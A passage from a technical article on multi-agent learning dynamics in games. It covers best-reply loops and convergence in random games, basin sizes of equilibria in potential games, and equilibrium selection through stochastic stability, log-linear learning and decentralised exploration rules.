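| Antisymmetric | 1 − 1/m | 0.9 | ½ log m | of order √m |
| Zero-sum | (m!)²/(2m − 1)! | 0.0001 | ½ log m | of order √m |
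| Common-interest | m²/(2m − 1) | 5.3 | about m/2, all equilibria | none |

The number of loops grows logarithmically with the number of actions. In a game with independent rewards, increasing the actions from 100 to 10,000 adds only about 2.3 loops.

Symmetric games have more loops because many come in pairs. If the agents can go round a loop, they can also go round its mirror image with their roles exchanged. Some loops with odd ℓ are their own mirror images.

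Random zero-sum games have about as many loops of each length as games with independent rewards, but almost no deterministic equilibria. With ten actions each, only about one game in 9,200 has one, so agents that compete directly and do not randomise almost always end in a loop when they follow best replies.

### Better replies can do better than best replies

Two agents can avoid these loops through better-reply updating, in which an agent picks at random among all actions that improve on its current one instead of always choosing the best one. Heinrich and colleagues cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that better-reply updating reaches an equilibrium with probability approaching 1 in large two-agent games that have one.

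Agents in a best-reply loop have few ways out, because each has only one best reply to each of the other's actions. They have many more if they can switch to any better reply. After the other agent moves, an agent's current action is effectively a random choice against the new action, so on average about half of its remaining actions improve on it. Most of these lead out of the loop. In matching pennies, the loop already includes every action, so allowing better replies doesn't help.

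An agent that always takes the largest available gain can therefore do worse in the long run than one that accepts any gain. The theorem concerns whether the agents reach an equilibrium and does not guarantee that they reach it quickly.

### Many agents in random order

Adding a third agent also gives best replies more ways to escape a cycle, provided the agents update in random order. In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) study many agents with two actions each, where better and best replies are the same. If rewards never tie and the game has an equilibrium, the probability of reaching one approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

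The agents can fail to reach an equilibrium only if they enter a trap, which is a sink set with more than one member. The smallest trap has four joint actions. Two agents cycle through them as in matching pennies, and none of the other N − 2 agents can gain by switching at any of the four. The condition on the other agents holds with probability 2^(−4(N − 2)). A game with ten agents therefore has only about 0.0000003 such traps on average, counting every place one could occur. When a large game has no equilibrium, as in 37% of cases, the agents keep moving forever within a much larger sink set.

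Heinrich and colleagues conjecture that updating in random order also works with more than two actions if there are at least three agents. In their simulations, the share of runs that reached an equilibrium was already near 63% with few agents and few actions.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* covers games that have more agents than any agent has actions. As Karelas and colleagues report it, the paper proves that in all but an exponentially small fraction of such games that have an equilibrium, a best-reply path leads from every non-equilibrium joint action to every equilibrium. In those games, agents who move in random order are certain to settle. If there are several equilibria, each has a positive probability of being reached from every non-equilibrium start, but the result does not establish whether these probabilities are nearly equal or very different.

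### Ties create both equilibria and traps

Rewards often tie in practice, for example when agents can only win or lose. Let α be the probability that two independent rewards are equal. If winning and losing are equally likely, α is 1/2. An agent still moves only if it strictly gains, so ties remove arrows from the best-reply graph.

With N agents and two actions each, a joint action is an equilibrium if none of the N possible switches is a strict gain. Each switch meets this condition with probability (1 + α)/2, so the average number of equilibria is

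2^N × ((1 + α)/2)^N = (1 + α)^N.

Twenty agents who can only win or lose have about 3,300 equilibria on average, compared with one when there are no ties.

Some of these equilibria may be unreachable. If every switch at an equilibrium is a tie, no arrow leads into it, and agents can be there only if they start there. The average number of such isolated equilibria is (2α)^N, which grows with N if α exceeds 1/2 and shrinks if α is smaller. Amiet and colleagues show that the same threshold applies to all unreachable equilibria. When α is below 1/2, every equilibrium is reachable from a given start in all sufficiently large games, and when α is above 1/2, the number of unreachable equilibria grows without limit.

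Ties also make traps more common, because fewer arrows lead out. The average number of four-member traps grows roughly like

[2 × ((1 + α)/2)⁴]^N.

The quantity in square brackets exceeds 1 when α is greater than 2^(3/4) − 1, or about 0.68. For positive α below this value, large games almost never contain a trap, and Amiet and colleagues proved that best replies in random order reach an equilibrium with probability approaching 1.

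Collevecchio and colleagues extended the result to every α strictly between 0 and 1. Above 0.68, a large game contains many traps but far more equilibria. For 20 agents and α = 0.9, the formulas give an average of about 376,000 equilibria and only about 15 four-member traps. Being outnumbered is not quite enough to make traps harmless, since they might lie in places that agents visit first. The proof therefore also examines where they are:

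1. Traps and equilibria that lie close together form clusters, and the agents come across many clusters.
2. With high probability, these clusters contain only equilibria.
3. Each time the agents reach the edge of a cluster, they have a reasonable chance of ending at one of its equilibria. The number of visits this requires grows only polynomially with N, and there are far more clusters than that.

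The theorem also covers a random walk that ignores the rewards and stops only when it reaches an equilibrium by chance, so it is little evidence of how well best replies work as a search method. In simulations with 15 agents, best replies typically needed fewer steps than the random walk, and both needed fewer steps as ties became more common.

### Do loops predict the failure of other learning rules?

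Few people or programs follow best replies exactly. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, therefore tested whether best-reply loops predict when other rules fail to converge in two-agent games. They used six rules:

- reinforcement learning, in which agents repeat actions that paid more than they had come to expect;
- fictitious play, in which each agent replies to the frequencies of the other's past actions;
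- replicator dynamics, without noise;
- experience-weighted attraction, a general rule that fits experiments with people well;
- a noisy version of that rule, in which agents update after every single move they observe;
- a forward-looking version, in which each agent predicts the other's next update and responds to it.

The predictor is the number of actions per agent that lie on loops, divided by that number plus the number of equilibria. It equals 2/3 for a game with one equilibrium and one loop of two actions per agent. For games with 30 actions and independent rewards, it averages 0.70, which matches the exact two-agent formula for the probability of not reaching an equilibrium.

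Pangallo and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 20 actions per agent and ran each rule from 100 starting points in each game. They grouped the games by the number and length of their loops and compared each group's score with how often each rule failed to converge. The weighted R² (1 would mean a perfect linear relation) was above 0.75 for every rule. Grouping averages out differences between individual games, so the score is less reliable for any one game.

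Fictitious play and reinforcement learning converged more often than predicted. Fictitious play can settle at equilibria in randomised policies, which best replies cannot reach. Some runs, however, failed to converge even in games without loops. On average, convergence under one learning rule coincided with convergence under another only about 60% of the time.

Much of the discrepancy arises because the best-reply graph does not record how close rewards are. In the original games, an agent that learns gradually may choose an action worth 15 over one worth 16 and so break out of the loop. In a second test, Pangallo and colleagues removed these near-ties by setting every best reply's reward to 1 and every other reward to 0, which leaves the graph unchanged. The relation then became almost perfect for every rule except fictitious play.

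Agents that fail to converge usually behave chaotically rather than following the best-reply loops. Pangallo and colleagues hypothesize that loops are a sign of a more complicated reward structure that makes learning difficult. The experiment shows that loops correlate with failure to converge, but not that they cause it.

### Real games are not random draws

An obvious objection to these results is that real games are not drawn at random. Engineers and institutions design many of them, often so that play will reach an equilibrium. Best-reply updating always reaches one in team games and potential games, but these make up a tiny fraction of random games.

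Pangallo and colleagues defend the use of random games by comparing it with work in ecology. Robert May showed in the 1970s that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists began to ask how they differ from random ones. Random games can serve as a similar baseline. With ten actions per agent and a correlation of −0.7 between the agents' rewards, only 2.7% of random games have no loops. If a competitive game with many actions does settle, some special feature of it probably explains why.

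Random, unrelated payoffs are a reasonable baseline, but the percentages don't reliably predict how often a particular system will settle. The line-walkers always settle, while a random game of the same size, with two agents and 32 policies each, settles about 29% of the time when agents take turns.

In a stochastic game, the costs of different joint policies are generally not independent, even if the game's costs and transition probabilities are drawn at random. This is because two policies that differ in a single state often lead to similar costs.

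Small departures from independence can also reverse the conclusion. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini on two-agent games in which each joint action gives both agents the same reward with probability p and unrelated rewards otherwise. As the number of actions grows, the probability that best replies reach an equilibrium falls towards zero if p is zero, but approaches 1 if p is fixed at any value above zero.

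## Which equilibrium is reached when the agents' interests are aligned?

In a potential game, agents who take turns always reach an equilibrium, but a large game may have hundreds of them. Collevecchio and colleagues calculate how often two agents reach good and poor equilibria in a random potential game. They find that good equilibria have only slightly larger basins of attraction.

### Random potential games

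In a single-state game, two agents have K actions each. The K² joint actions are numbered from 1 (best) to K² (worst), and the numbers are placed at random in a K × K table. The first agent picks the row and the second picks the column. Their rewards need not be equal, as long as each agent prefers lower numbers when it compares its own actions against a fixed action of the other.

A cell is an equilibrium if it holds the lowest number in its row and its column. The row and column together contain 2K − 1 cells, and each is equally likely to hold the lowest number. There are K² cells, so

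expected number of equilibria = K² × 1/(2K − 1) = K²/(2K − 1),

which is about K/2 when K is large. Games with unrelated payoffs have only one on average. The actual number is rarely far from K/2. A limit theorem that Karelas and colleagues list implies a standard deviation of about √(K/8), so a game with 1,000 actions per agent has about 500 equilibria, give or take 11.

### A small game worked by hand

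Here is one such table for K = 4:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | **1** | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| **b** | 14 | 7 | **3** | 16 |
| **c** | 8 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| **d** | 11 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

The equilibria are (a, a), which holds the 1, and (b, c), which holds the 3. If the first agent opens, only the starting column matters:

- From column a, it picks row a, and the pair is at 1.
- From column b, it picks row a, where the number is 2. The second agent then moves to column a, and the pair is at 1.
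- From column c, it picks row b, and the pair is at 3.
- From column d, it picks row c, where the number is 5. The second agent moves to column c, where it is 4, and the first agent moves to row b, where it is 3.

If the first agent opens, each basin consists of two whole columns, so a random start leads to the best equilibrium with probability 1/2. If the second agent opens, the basins consist of whole rows. Only row a then leads to the best equilibrium, because the lowest number in every other row is in column c, so the probability falls to 1/4. If a fair coin decides who opens, the probability is 3/8.

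Which agent moves first can therefore matter a great deal in a particular game. However, as with unrelated payoffs, neither the choice of first agent nor a random turn order affects the averages over all random two-agent games.

### The size of each basin

List the equilibria of a large random game from best to worst. Collevecchio and colleagues prove that the equilibrium at position xK in this list, where x lies between 0 and 1/2, attracts on average a share of about

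**exp(√(1 − 2x)) / K**

of all starts. This is about 2.72/K for the best equilibria, 2.03/K for those in the middle of the list and 1/K for the worst. Each column makes up 1/K of the starts, so the best equilibrium attracts 2.72 columns on average, while the worst attract hardly anything except their own.

Adding up the basins gives the probability that the agents end at one of the best xK equilibria:

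**(1 − √(1 − 2x)) × exp(√(1 − 2x)).**

If one divides the list into fifths, the probabilities are:

| Equilibria | Best replies end there | An equilibrium picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 25.8% | 20% |
| Second fifth | 23.1% | 20% |
| Middle fifth | 20.3% | 20% |
| Fourth fifth | 17.3% | 20% |
| Worst fifth | 13.5% | 20% |

The agents reach an equilibrium in the better half of the list with probability 0.59. The average position of the equilibrium they reach is (e − 5/2)K, or about 0.22K, where e ≈ 2.718 is Euler's number. Picking an equilibrium at random would give 0.25K. With 1,000 actions per agent, best replies lead on average to about the 218th of 500 equilibria, compared with the 250th for a random pick.

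These formulas are limits for large K, but one can calculate the average basin of the best equilibrium exactly. With 10 actions per agent, it contains 24.8% of starts, compared with 27.2% from the limit formula. With 50 actions, the figures are 5.34% and 5.44%.

Even a poor equilibrium ranks high among all joint actions. Collevecchio and colleagues show that in large games the worst equilibrium's rank, counted from the best joint action, is almost certainly at most slightly above K log K, where K is the number of actions per agent and log is the natural logarithm. With two agents and 1,000 actions each, K log K is about 6,900 out of a million joint actions, so any equilibrium the agents reach should be among the best 1%.

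A high rank does not guarantee a high reward, however, because the second-best joint action may be far worse than the best.

### Why better equilibria attract more

The proof places 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, each in a random empty cell of the table. A number creates an equilibrium exactly when its row and column are both empty as it is placed, because every later number in that row and column will be higher. In the small game, 1 and 3 do this. The 2 lands in a row that already contains the 1, and the 4 lands in a column that already contains the 3. Once the 5 is in place, no column is empty, so no later number can create an equilibrium.

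If a share u of the rows is empty, the next number lands in an empty row with probability of about u. After sK numbers, the share of empty rows is therefore about e^(−s), and the same is true of columns. A new number lands in an empty row and an empty column with probability e^(−2s), so the table by then contains about

K × (1 − e^(−2s))/2

equilibria. This approaches K/2 as s grows, which agrees with the earlier count. Setting it equal to xK shows how full the table is when the equilibrium at position xK appears: the share of rows and columns still empty is u = √(1 − 2x).

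Call this equilibrium E. Its basin depends on what the table looks like when E appears:

1. E's own column belongs to its basin.
2. All other occupied columns lead to better equilibria. The opening agent's reply there already reaches a lower number than E's, and later replies only reduce it further.
3. The remaining uK columns are empty and may lead to E. From such a column, the opening agent's reply lands in E's row with probability 1/K, and the other agent then moves to E. The reply may instead land in an empty row, from which the next reply may land in E's column, and so on.

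To find the chance of a longer path, note that the reply at move t must be the lowest of about tK numbers that the agents have compared so far. Any particular cell is therefore the reply with probability of about 1/(tK). About uK cells keep the path among empty rows and columns, so the path continues with probability u/t. It makes ℓ such moves with probability u^ℓ/ℓ!, and the next reply lands in E's row or column with probability 1/((ℓ + 1)K). Adding up all path lengths and all uK empty columns gives

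u + u²/2! + u³/3! + … = e^u − 1.

Including E's own column, the basin contains e^u columns on average, as in the theorem. An equilibrium that appears early has a larger basin because many rows and columns are still empty, and some of them later lead to it.

### How long settling takes

Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, derive the distribution of the number of moves in the same two-agent game. As in each of the two sequences of simultaneous replies, the agents stop after move t with probability of about t/(t + 1). Multiplying the chances of moving on gives

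P(no equilibrium after t moves) ≈ 1/(t + 1)!.

The probability that the path continues is 1/2 after one move, 1/6 after two and 1/24 after three. The average length is e − 1, or about 1.72 moves, and the variance is about 0.77. Giving the agents more actions does not lengthen the path, but each agent then has more alternatives to compare at every move.

*Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games* (Durand and Gaujal, 2016) considers N agents with A actions each, who take turns in a fixed rotation. In the worst game, they need N × A^(N−1) turns to reach an equilibrium. The average over random potential games is about 1.78N turns when N is large, whatever the number of actions. For ten agents with four actions each, the worst case is about 2.6 million turns, while the formula for the average gives about 18.

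On average, only about log N + c of those turns change the joint action, where c is at most 1.78. To see where log N comes from, suppose that no two agents ever check the same alternative, a simplification that Durand and Gaujal show has almost no effect on the average. Let d be the probability that the next agent can improve. Each switch replaces d with a random number between 0 and d, so log d falls by 1 on average. The group settles when all the other agents in turn find nothing better, which becomes likely once d is around 1/N, after about log N switches.

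Durand and Gaujal also prove that in these games best replies find an equilibrium faster than any other search in which agents look only at their own alternatives. A fixed rotation is asymptotically the fastest order for reaching an equilibrium, though in large games with unrelated payoffs and three or more agents it almost always fails to reach one. These results do not show which equilibrium the group reaches.

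### When interests only partly agree

Few real systems are perfect teams. Mimun and colleagues therefore also study the partly aligned games mentioned earlier, in which the agents' rewards for a joint action are equal with probability p and unrelated otherwise. A joint action with equal rewards is an equilibrium with probability 1/(2K − 1), and one with unrelated rewards with probability 1/K². The expected number of equilibria is therefore

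p × K²/(2K − 1) + (1 − p).

With 1,000 actions and p = 0.1, this is about 51, so even a weak common interest creates many equilibria. Mimun and colleagues prove that best replies almost always reach an equilibrium in large games even if p shrinks as K grows, as long as p shrinks more slowly than any power of K, as 1/log K does.

A rough calculation suggests why so little agreement is enough. When the first agent has just replied, its reward is the best of K. With probability p the second agent receives the same high reward, and in about half of those cases it has no better action. The pair therefore stops with probability about p/2 at each turn, or after about 2/p turns on average. To enter a loop, an agent must repeat an earlier action, which takes about √(πK) turns on average. With p = 0.1 and K = 1,000, stopping takes about 20 turns and looping about 56. By this estimate the pair reaches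 an equilibrium in roughly 87% of games, compared with 5.5% when p is zero.

### Games the basin theorem does not cover

The basin theorem applies only when p is 1, and it describes averages over many games. In a single game, the best equilibrium can have a much larger or smaller basin than the formula gives. The theorem also leaves out three common situations:

- **More than two agents.** An agent then replies to a combination of several actions, and the argument about rows and columns no longer applies.
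- **Several states.** One can treat each policy as an action, but the values of different policies are then related. The line-walkers have 32 policies each, so a random potential game of the same size would have about 16 equilibria with basins of different sizes. They actually have 32, all with basins of the same size, because each agent simply copies the other's list.
- **Simultaneous updates.** Two agents who always move together usually enter a two-cycle in large random potential games, as Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues proved.

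### Basins under gradual learning

Many learning algorithms shift probability between actions a little at a time instead of jumping to a best reply. These algorithms start from a randomised joint policy, and the size of an equilibrium's basin is the share of all such policies that lead to it.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculate basins for replicator dynamics without noise. Under this rule, the probability of an action grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its expected reward exceeds the agent's average. One of their examples is the Stag Hunt:

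| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 5 each | 0 and 4 |
| **Hare** | 4 and 0 | 2 each |

Both agents do best at (Stag, Stag), but an agent that hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agents' probabilities of choosing Stag. The boundary between the basins can be found in three steps:

1. The logarithm of p₁²(1 − p₁) changes at the rate −(3p₁ − 2)(3p₂ − 2). The logarithm of p₂²(1 − p₂) changes at the same rate, so the ratio of the two quantities stays constant as the agents learn.
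2. Starts on the boundary lead to the randomised equilibrium, where p₁ = p₂ = 2/3 and the ratio is 1. Every point on the boundary must therefore satisfy p₁²(1 − p₁) = p₂²(1 − p₂).
3. Apart from the diagonal p₁ = p₂, the solution is the curve p₂ = (1 − p₁ + √(1 + 2p₁ − 3p₁²))/2. The area below it is (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.736.

The agents therefore end at (Hare, Hare) from 73.6% of starts, although both would be better off at (Stag, Stag).

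Subtracting 4 from an agent's reward whenever the other agent chooses Stag does not affect how an agent compares its own actions, so the learning paths and basins stay the same. But (Stag, Stag) now gives each agent 1, (Hare, Hare) still gives each 2, and mismatches give each 0. (Hare, Hare), which has the larger basin, is now the better equilibrium. The basins depend on what an agent gains or loses when it alone switches actions, which need not reflect how good an equilibrium is for the group.

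For a general version of this coordination game, in which one equilibrium pays 1 and the other pays w ≥ 1, Panageas and Piliouras bound the ratio between the best reward and the average reward over random starts. Rearranged, the bound shows that

**w/(w + 1) ≤ share of starts that lead to the better equilibrium ≤ 1 − 2/(w + 1)².**

For w = 2 the limits are 0.667 and 0.778, on either side of the exact 0.736.

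Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, compare replicator dynamics with gradient descent, in which the speed of change does not depend on an action's current probability. They prove that both rules converge to an equilibrium from randomised starts in almost all potential games. In the coordination game, the basin boundary under gradient descent is a straight line, and the better equilibrium attracts exactly 1 − 2/(w + 1)² of starts. The rules compare as follows:

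| Updating rule | Start | Better equilibrium, w = 2 | Better equilibrium, w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies, one at a time | random deterministic policies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best replies, one at a time | random randomised policies | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| Replicator dynamics | random randomised policies | 0.736 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Gradient descent | random randomised policies | 0.778 | 0.98 |

Much of the advantage of gradual learning in this game comes from the starting points. An agent facing a deterministic policy matches it whatever the rewards, but an agent facing a randomised policy weighs each reward by its probability, and so picks the better convention unless the other agent strongly favours the worse one.

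Sakos and colleagues prove that, in symmetric potential games with two agents and two actions each, gradient descent achieves a higher average reward than replicator dynamics only if the best equilibrium is also risk-dominant. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin. In the Stag Hunt, the best equilibrium is (Stag, Stag), but Hare is the best reply to such a partner. Gradient descent reaches (Stag, Stag) from 22% of starts, while replicator dynamics reaches it from 26%. When the best equilibrium is risk-dominant, the best possible reward is at most twice the average reward under gradient descent, and some games come arbitrarily close to this limit.

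Sakos and colleagues also simulated larger coordination games, in which two agents earn a reward only if their actions match, and the reward differs for each matching pair. They ran both rules from 1,000 starts in each of 100 random games per size. With 20 actions per agent, the best reward was on average 1.11 times the mean reward under gradient descent and 1.21 times the mean reward under replicator dynamics. Best replies from a random deterministic start would reach each of the 20 equilibria equally often, so the best reward would be about twice the mean if the rewards were evenly spread between zero and the maximum.

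## How likely is the joint policy that is best for the group, and can the odds be raised?

In large random potential games, better equilibria have somewhat larger basins on average, but a particular team can do far worse. Altabaa and colleagues remark that in some teams, with some updating rules, the agents reach the best joint policy only if they start there. This happens because agents consider only their current best replies and keep no record of earlier results, so a group can pass next to a much better outcome without turning back.

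### A team that almost always misses its best outcome

In the following one-state game, each of N agents chooses a or b. If all of them choose a, everyone receives 1. Otherwise, everyone receives (number choosing b)/(2N). With ten agents, everyone receives 0.5 if all choose b, but only 0.05 if exactly one does.

An agent's best reply is a only if all the others play a. If at least one other agent plays b, joining it adds 1/(2N) to the reward. The only equilibria are therefore all-a and all-b, and the number of agents playing b determines what happens next:

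- If nobody plays b, the group is at all-a and stays there.
- If exactly one agent plays b, everyone is dissatisfied. That agent would rather play a, and all the others would rather play b.
- If two or more play b, they are satisfied and the rest want to join them, so the group ends at all-b.

Suppose one randomly chosen agent updates at a time. A group with a single b reaches all-a only if the agent playing b is the first to update, which has probability 1/N. If all starts are equally likely,

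probability of reaching all-a = 2^(−N) + N × 2^(−N) × 1/N = **2^(1−N)**.

This is about 0.2% for ten agents and about one in 524,000 for twenty.

Simultaneous updating with inertia 1/2 does slightly worse. When exactly one agent plays b, every agent is dissatisfied and switches with probability 1/2, so the next joint action is uniformly random. The probability x of reaching all-a from a random start therefore satisfies x = 2^(−N) + N × 2^(−N) × x, which gives x = 1/(2^N − N). For ten agents this is about 0.1%.

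Without inertia, the remark of Altabaa and colleagues is literally true of this game if there are at least three agents. If only one agent starts with b, it switches to a while all the others switch to b. At the next update, the one agent now playing a switches back to b. Play reaches all-a only if it starts there.

If the agents have inertia or take turns, the remark can be literally true only if no agent would lose by leaving the optimum. If a single agent has left the optimum at a loss, it may be the only one to move at the next update, and its best reply then restores the best possible result. Play can therefore reach an optimum from some other start, though the probability may be tiny.

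Making agents more likely to start with the good action greatly raises the odds. If each agent independently chooses action a at the start with probability p, one-at-a-time updating reaches all-a with probability p^(N−1). For ten agents, that is 39% when p is 0.9 and 91% when p is 0.99. Raising p requires knowing in advance which action is the good one. Without that knowledge, one could restart the group from random joint actions and keep the best result, but ten agents would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of finding all-a.

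### Mistakes that never stop

Another approach is to let agents keep making occasional mistakes. Suppose one random agent updates at a time, playing its best reply with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε. The group can then get from any joint action to any other, so it never settles permanently. In the long run, it spends a fixed share of its time at each joint action, and these shares do not depend on where it started.

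Young's 1993 paper on conventions uses this idea, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob published a similar analysis the same year. A joint policy is stochastically stable if its long-run share stays positive as the rate of mistakes goes to zero. In the game above, mistakes move the group out of good equilibria and leave it at poor ones, the opposite of the hoped-for effect.

The long-run shares are easy to calculate because the number of agents playing b changes by at most one per update. Over a long time, the group must move from k to k + 1 about as often as it moves back. This gives the ratio between neighbouring shares:

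- From 0 to 1, the group moves with probability ε, and it moves back with probability (1 − ε)/N. The ratio of the shares is Nε/(1 − ε).
- From k to k + 1, for k of at least 1, it moves with probability (N − k)(1 − ε)/N, and it moves back with probability (k + 1)ε/N. The ratio is (N − k)(1 − ε)/((k + 1)ε).

Multiplying all the ratios from 0 to N gives

**share of time at all-b / share of time at all-a = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(N−2).**

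With ten agents and a mistake rate of one update in ten, the group spends 43 million times as long at all-b as at all-a. The ratio grows as mistakes become rarer, so only all-b, the worse equilibrium, is stochastically stable. With two agents, the group spends equal time at each equilibrium.

### Counting mistakes

The exponent N − 2 comes from counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Leaving all-a takes one mistake, because once one agent plays b, the others want to play b too. Leaving all-b takes N − 1 mistakes, because an agent willingly switches to a only after all the others have. These counts don't depend on the rewards at the two equilibria, so one mistake would be enough to leave all-a even if it were worth a million.

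With more than two equilibria, the count has to include indirect routes. Suppose a game has equilibria A, B and C, and moving between them takes this many mistakes:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from A** | – | 2 | 3 |
| **from B** | 1 | – | 3 |
| **from C** | 3 | 1 | – |

For each equilibrium, one looks for the cheapest set of routes that leads there from both of the others:

- For A, the routes C → B and B → A cost 1 + 1 = 2.
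- For B, the routes A → B and C → B cost 2 + 1 = 3.
- For C, the routes B → A and A → C cost 1 + 3 = 4.

A has the lowest total, so it is the only stochastically stable equilibrium. Going directly from C to A takes three mistakes, but going through B takes two.

Such a set of routes is called a tree, and the equilibrium to which all its routes lead is the root. Each possible move has a resistance, which is the power of ε in its probability. A correct update has resistance 0, one mistake has 1, and two simultaneous mistakes have 2. The stochastically stable joint policies are the roots of the trees with the lowest total resistance. This is Young's general theorem, as restated in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shamma and Li, 2024).

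The trees come from an exact formula for Markov chains, in which the long-run share of a joint policy is proportional to a sum over all trees that lead to it. Each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of its moves. When ε is very small, the trees with the lowest power of ε make up almost the whole sum.

### Making costly mistakes rarer

The selection changes if agents are less likely to make a mistake when it costs more. In log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume studied in 1993, one randomly chosen agent updates at a time. It picks each of its actions with a probability proportional to

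exp(β × the reward from that action, given what the others are doing).

Here β measures how strongly agents respond to rewards and is not the discount factor. At β = 0 agents choose at random, and as β grows their choices get closer to exact best replies.

In the ten-agent game, an agent that leaves all-a lowers the reward by 0.95, while one that leaves all-b lowers it by only 0.05. At β = 10, the updating agent mistakenly leaves all-a about once in 13,400 updates, but leaves all-b in 38% of updates.

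In a team game, the long-run share of each joint action is proportional to exp(β × its reward). When two joint actions x and y differ only in one agent's choice, that agent moves from x to y with probability proportional to exp(β × reward at y), and from y to x with probability proportional to exp(β × reward at x), with the same constant of proportionality. If the shares have the stated form, the group therefore moves from x to y as often as from y to x, so the shares stay the same.

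For the game above, adding up the weights of all joint actions gives

**long-run probability of all-a = e^β / (e^β + (1 + e^(β/(2N)))^N − 1).**

For ten agents, this is about 56% at β = 10 and 99.9% at β = 20.

The reversal happens because, under log-linear learning, the resistance of a mistake is the reward the agent gives up by making it. Leaving all-a has resistance 0.95. Leaving all-b takes nine mistakes with resistance 0.05 each, for a total of 0.45. The difference, 0.5, equals the difference between the rewards of all-a and all-b.

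In a potential game that is not a team game, the potential function replaces the reward in the weights, so log-linear learning favours the joint action with the highest potential, which may not be the best one for the group. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, an agent loses 1 by deviating alone from (Stag, Stag) and 2 by deviating alone from (Hare, Hare). (Hare, Hare) therefore has the higher potential, and log-linear learning selects it even though both agents prefer (Stag, Stag).

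### The price in waiting time

A long-run probability of 99.9% is of little use if the long run is too far away. From a random start, the ten agents usually drift towards all-b first, and then need a series of mistakes to get out. One can calculate the average wait by solving one equation for each possible number of agents playing b:

| β | Long-run probability of all-a | Average updates to get from all-b to all-a | Average updates before an agent leaves all-a |
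|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7% | 3,800 | 117 |
| 10 | 56% | 12,500 | 13,400 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 217,000 | 178 million |
| 40 | over 99.9999% | 264 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

A higher β keeps the group at all-a for longer, but also near all-b for longer. When β is large, the wait at all-b grows exponentially with β times the resistance of 0.45, so raising β by another 10 multiplies the wait by about e^4.5, or 90.

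A low β does not solve the problem either, because the average wait is at least 2^N − 1 updates for any β of zero or more. That is 1,023 updates for ten agents and over a billion for thirty. Following higher rewards does not take the group to all-a, because every switch from b to a lowers rewards except the last. With ten agents, a coordinator who tested each of the 1,024 joint actions once would find the best one sooner than log-linear learning does on average at any β in the table, but log-linear learning needs no coordinator.

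Other games can be much easier. If the reward rose with every agent that switched to a, there would be no poor equilibrium to escape. Waiting times depend on how much reward the group must give up on the way to the best equilibrium, as well as on how good that equilibrium is.

### Agents that see only their own rewards

An agent can use log-linear learning in the form above only if it knows what each of its actions would earn. A 2012 rule by Marden, Young and Pao, which Zhang and colleagues describe, instead gives each agent a mood. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c is a constant at least as large as the number of agents.

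1. A discontent agent picks an action at random.
2. A content agent repeats its last action, except that it tries a different one with probability ε^c.
3. A content agent stays content if the joint action has not changed. In all other cases, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1−reward) and is otherwise discontent.

High rewards make agents content, and content agents rarely experiment. The stochastically stable joint actions are those with the highest total reward, even if the game is not a potential game. The theorem assumes interdependence, which roughly means that any group of agents can affect the reward of someone outside it. The rule selects (Stag, Stag) in the Stag Hunt, but in other games it may select a joint action that is not an equilibrium. If a game has deterministic equilibria, a related rule by Pradelski and Young selects the one with the highest total reward.

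Moods change the stage at which the group waits. In the ten-agent game with ε = 0.1 and c = 10, agents who are all discontent try joint actions more or less at random and find all-a after roughly a thousand updates. They then each receive 1 and immediately become content. But if they start out content at all-b, each agent experiments only once in ten billion updates, so the group waits about a billion updates for the first experiment.

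In games with several states, an agent cannot judge a policy from one reward. The algorithm that Yongacoglu and colleagues announced in 2019 and published with full proofs in 2022 therefore uses exploration phases, as decentralised Q-learning does. Each agent again sees only the state, its own action and its own cost. This is realistic for some machines, such as a surface they cite on which an array of air jets moves a small object. An overhead camera sends the object's position to every jet's controller, but the controllers do not share their actions.

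At the end of each phase, every agent does the following:

1. It computes a cost score by adding up, over all states, the estimated Q-value of the action its policy chooses there.
2. It compares this score with its aspiration level, which is its lowest score over the last W phases plus a small tolerance.
3. If the score meets the aspiration level, the agent updates by best replies with inertia, but with a small probability γ it draws a random policy instead.
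4. If the score is too high, it draws a random policy with a much larger probability κ. Otherwise it may use any fixed updating rule.

The comparison works because, with exact Q-values, every agent's score in a team is lowest precisely at the best joint policies. An agent can therefore tell from its own costs whether the group is doing as well as it recently did. Each agent remembers only W phases, so that one unrealistically low estimate does not remain the standard forever.

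For any chosen ε, the joint policy is optimal with probability at least 1 − ε at every phase from some point on, provided that the phases are long enough, W is large enough, and γ is small enough relative to κ. This guarantee also covers common-interest games, where costs may differ but every agent prefers the same joint policies to all others. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe it as the first such guarantee for agents that cannot see each other's actions in games with several states.

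For an ideal process in which agents always know whether they are at an optimum, they prove that

long-run probability of an optimum ≥ 1 − G/(G + S),

where G is the sum of all agents' values of γ, and S is the product, over agents, of κ divided by the agent's number of policies. S is a lower bound on the chance that all agents draw an optimal joint policy at the same time. For the ten-agent game with κ = 1, S is 1/1,024. Ensuring a probability of 99% through this bound requires each agent to experiment at an optimum only about once in a million phases. With κ = 0.1, it requires about once in 10¹⁶ phases. The bound is pessimistic when best replies help the agents find the optimum, but in the ten-agent game they lead away from it.

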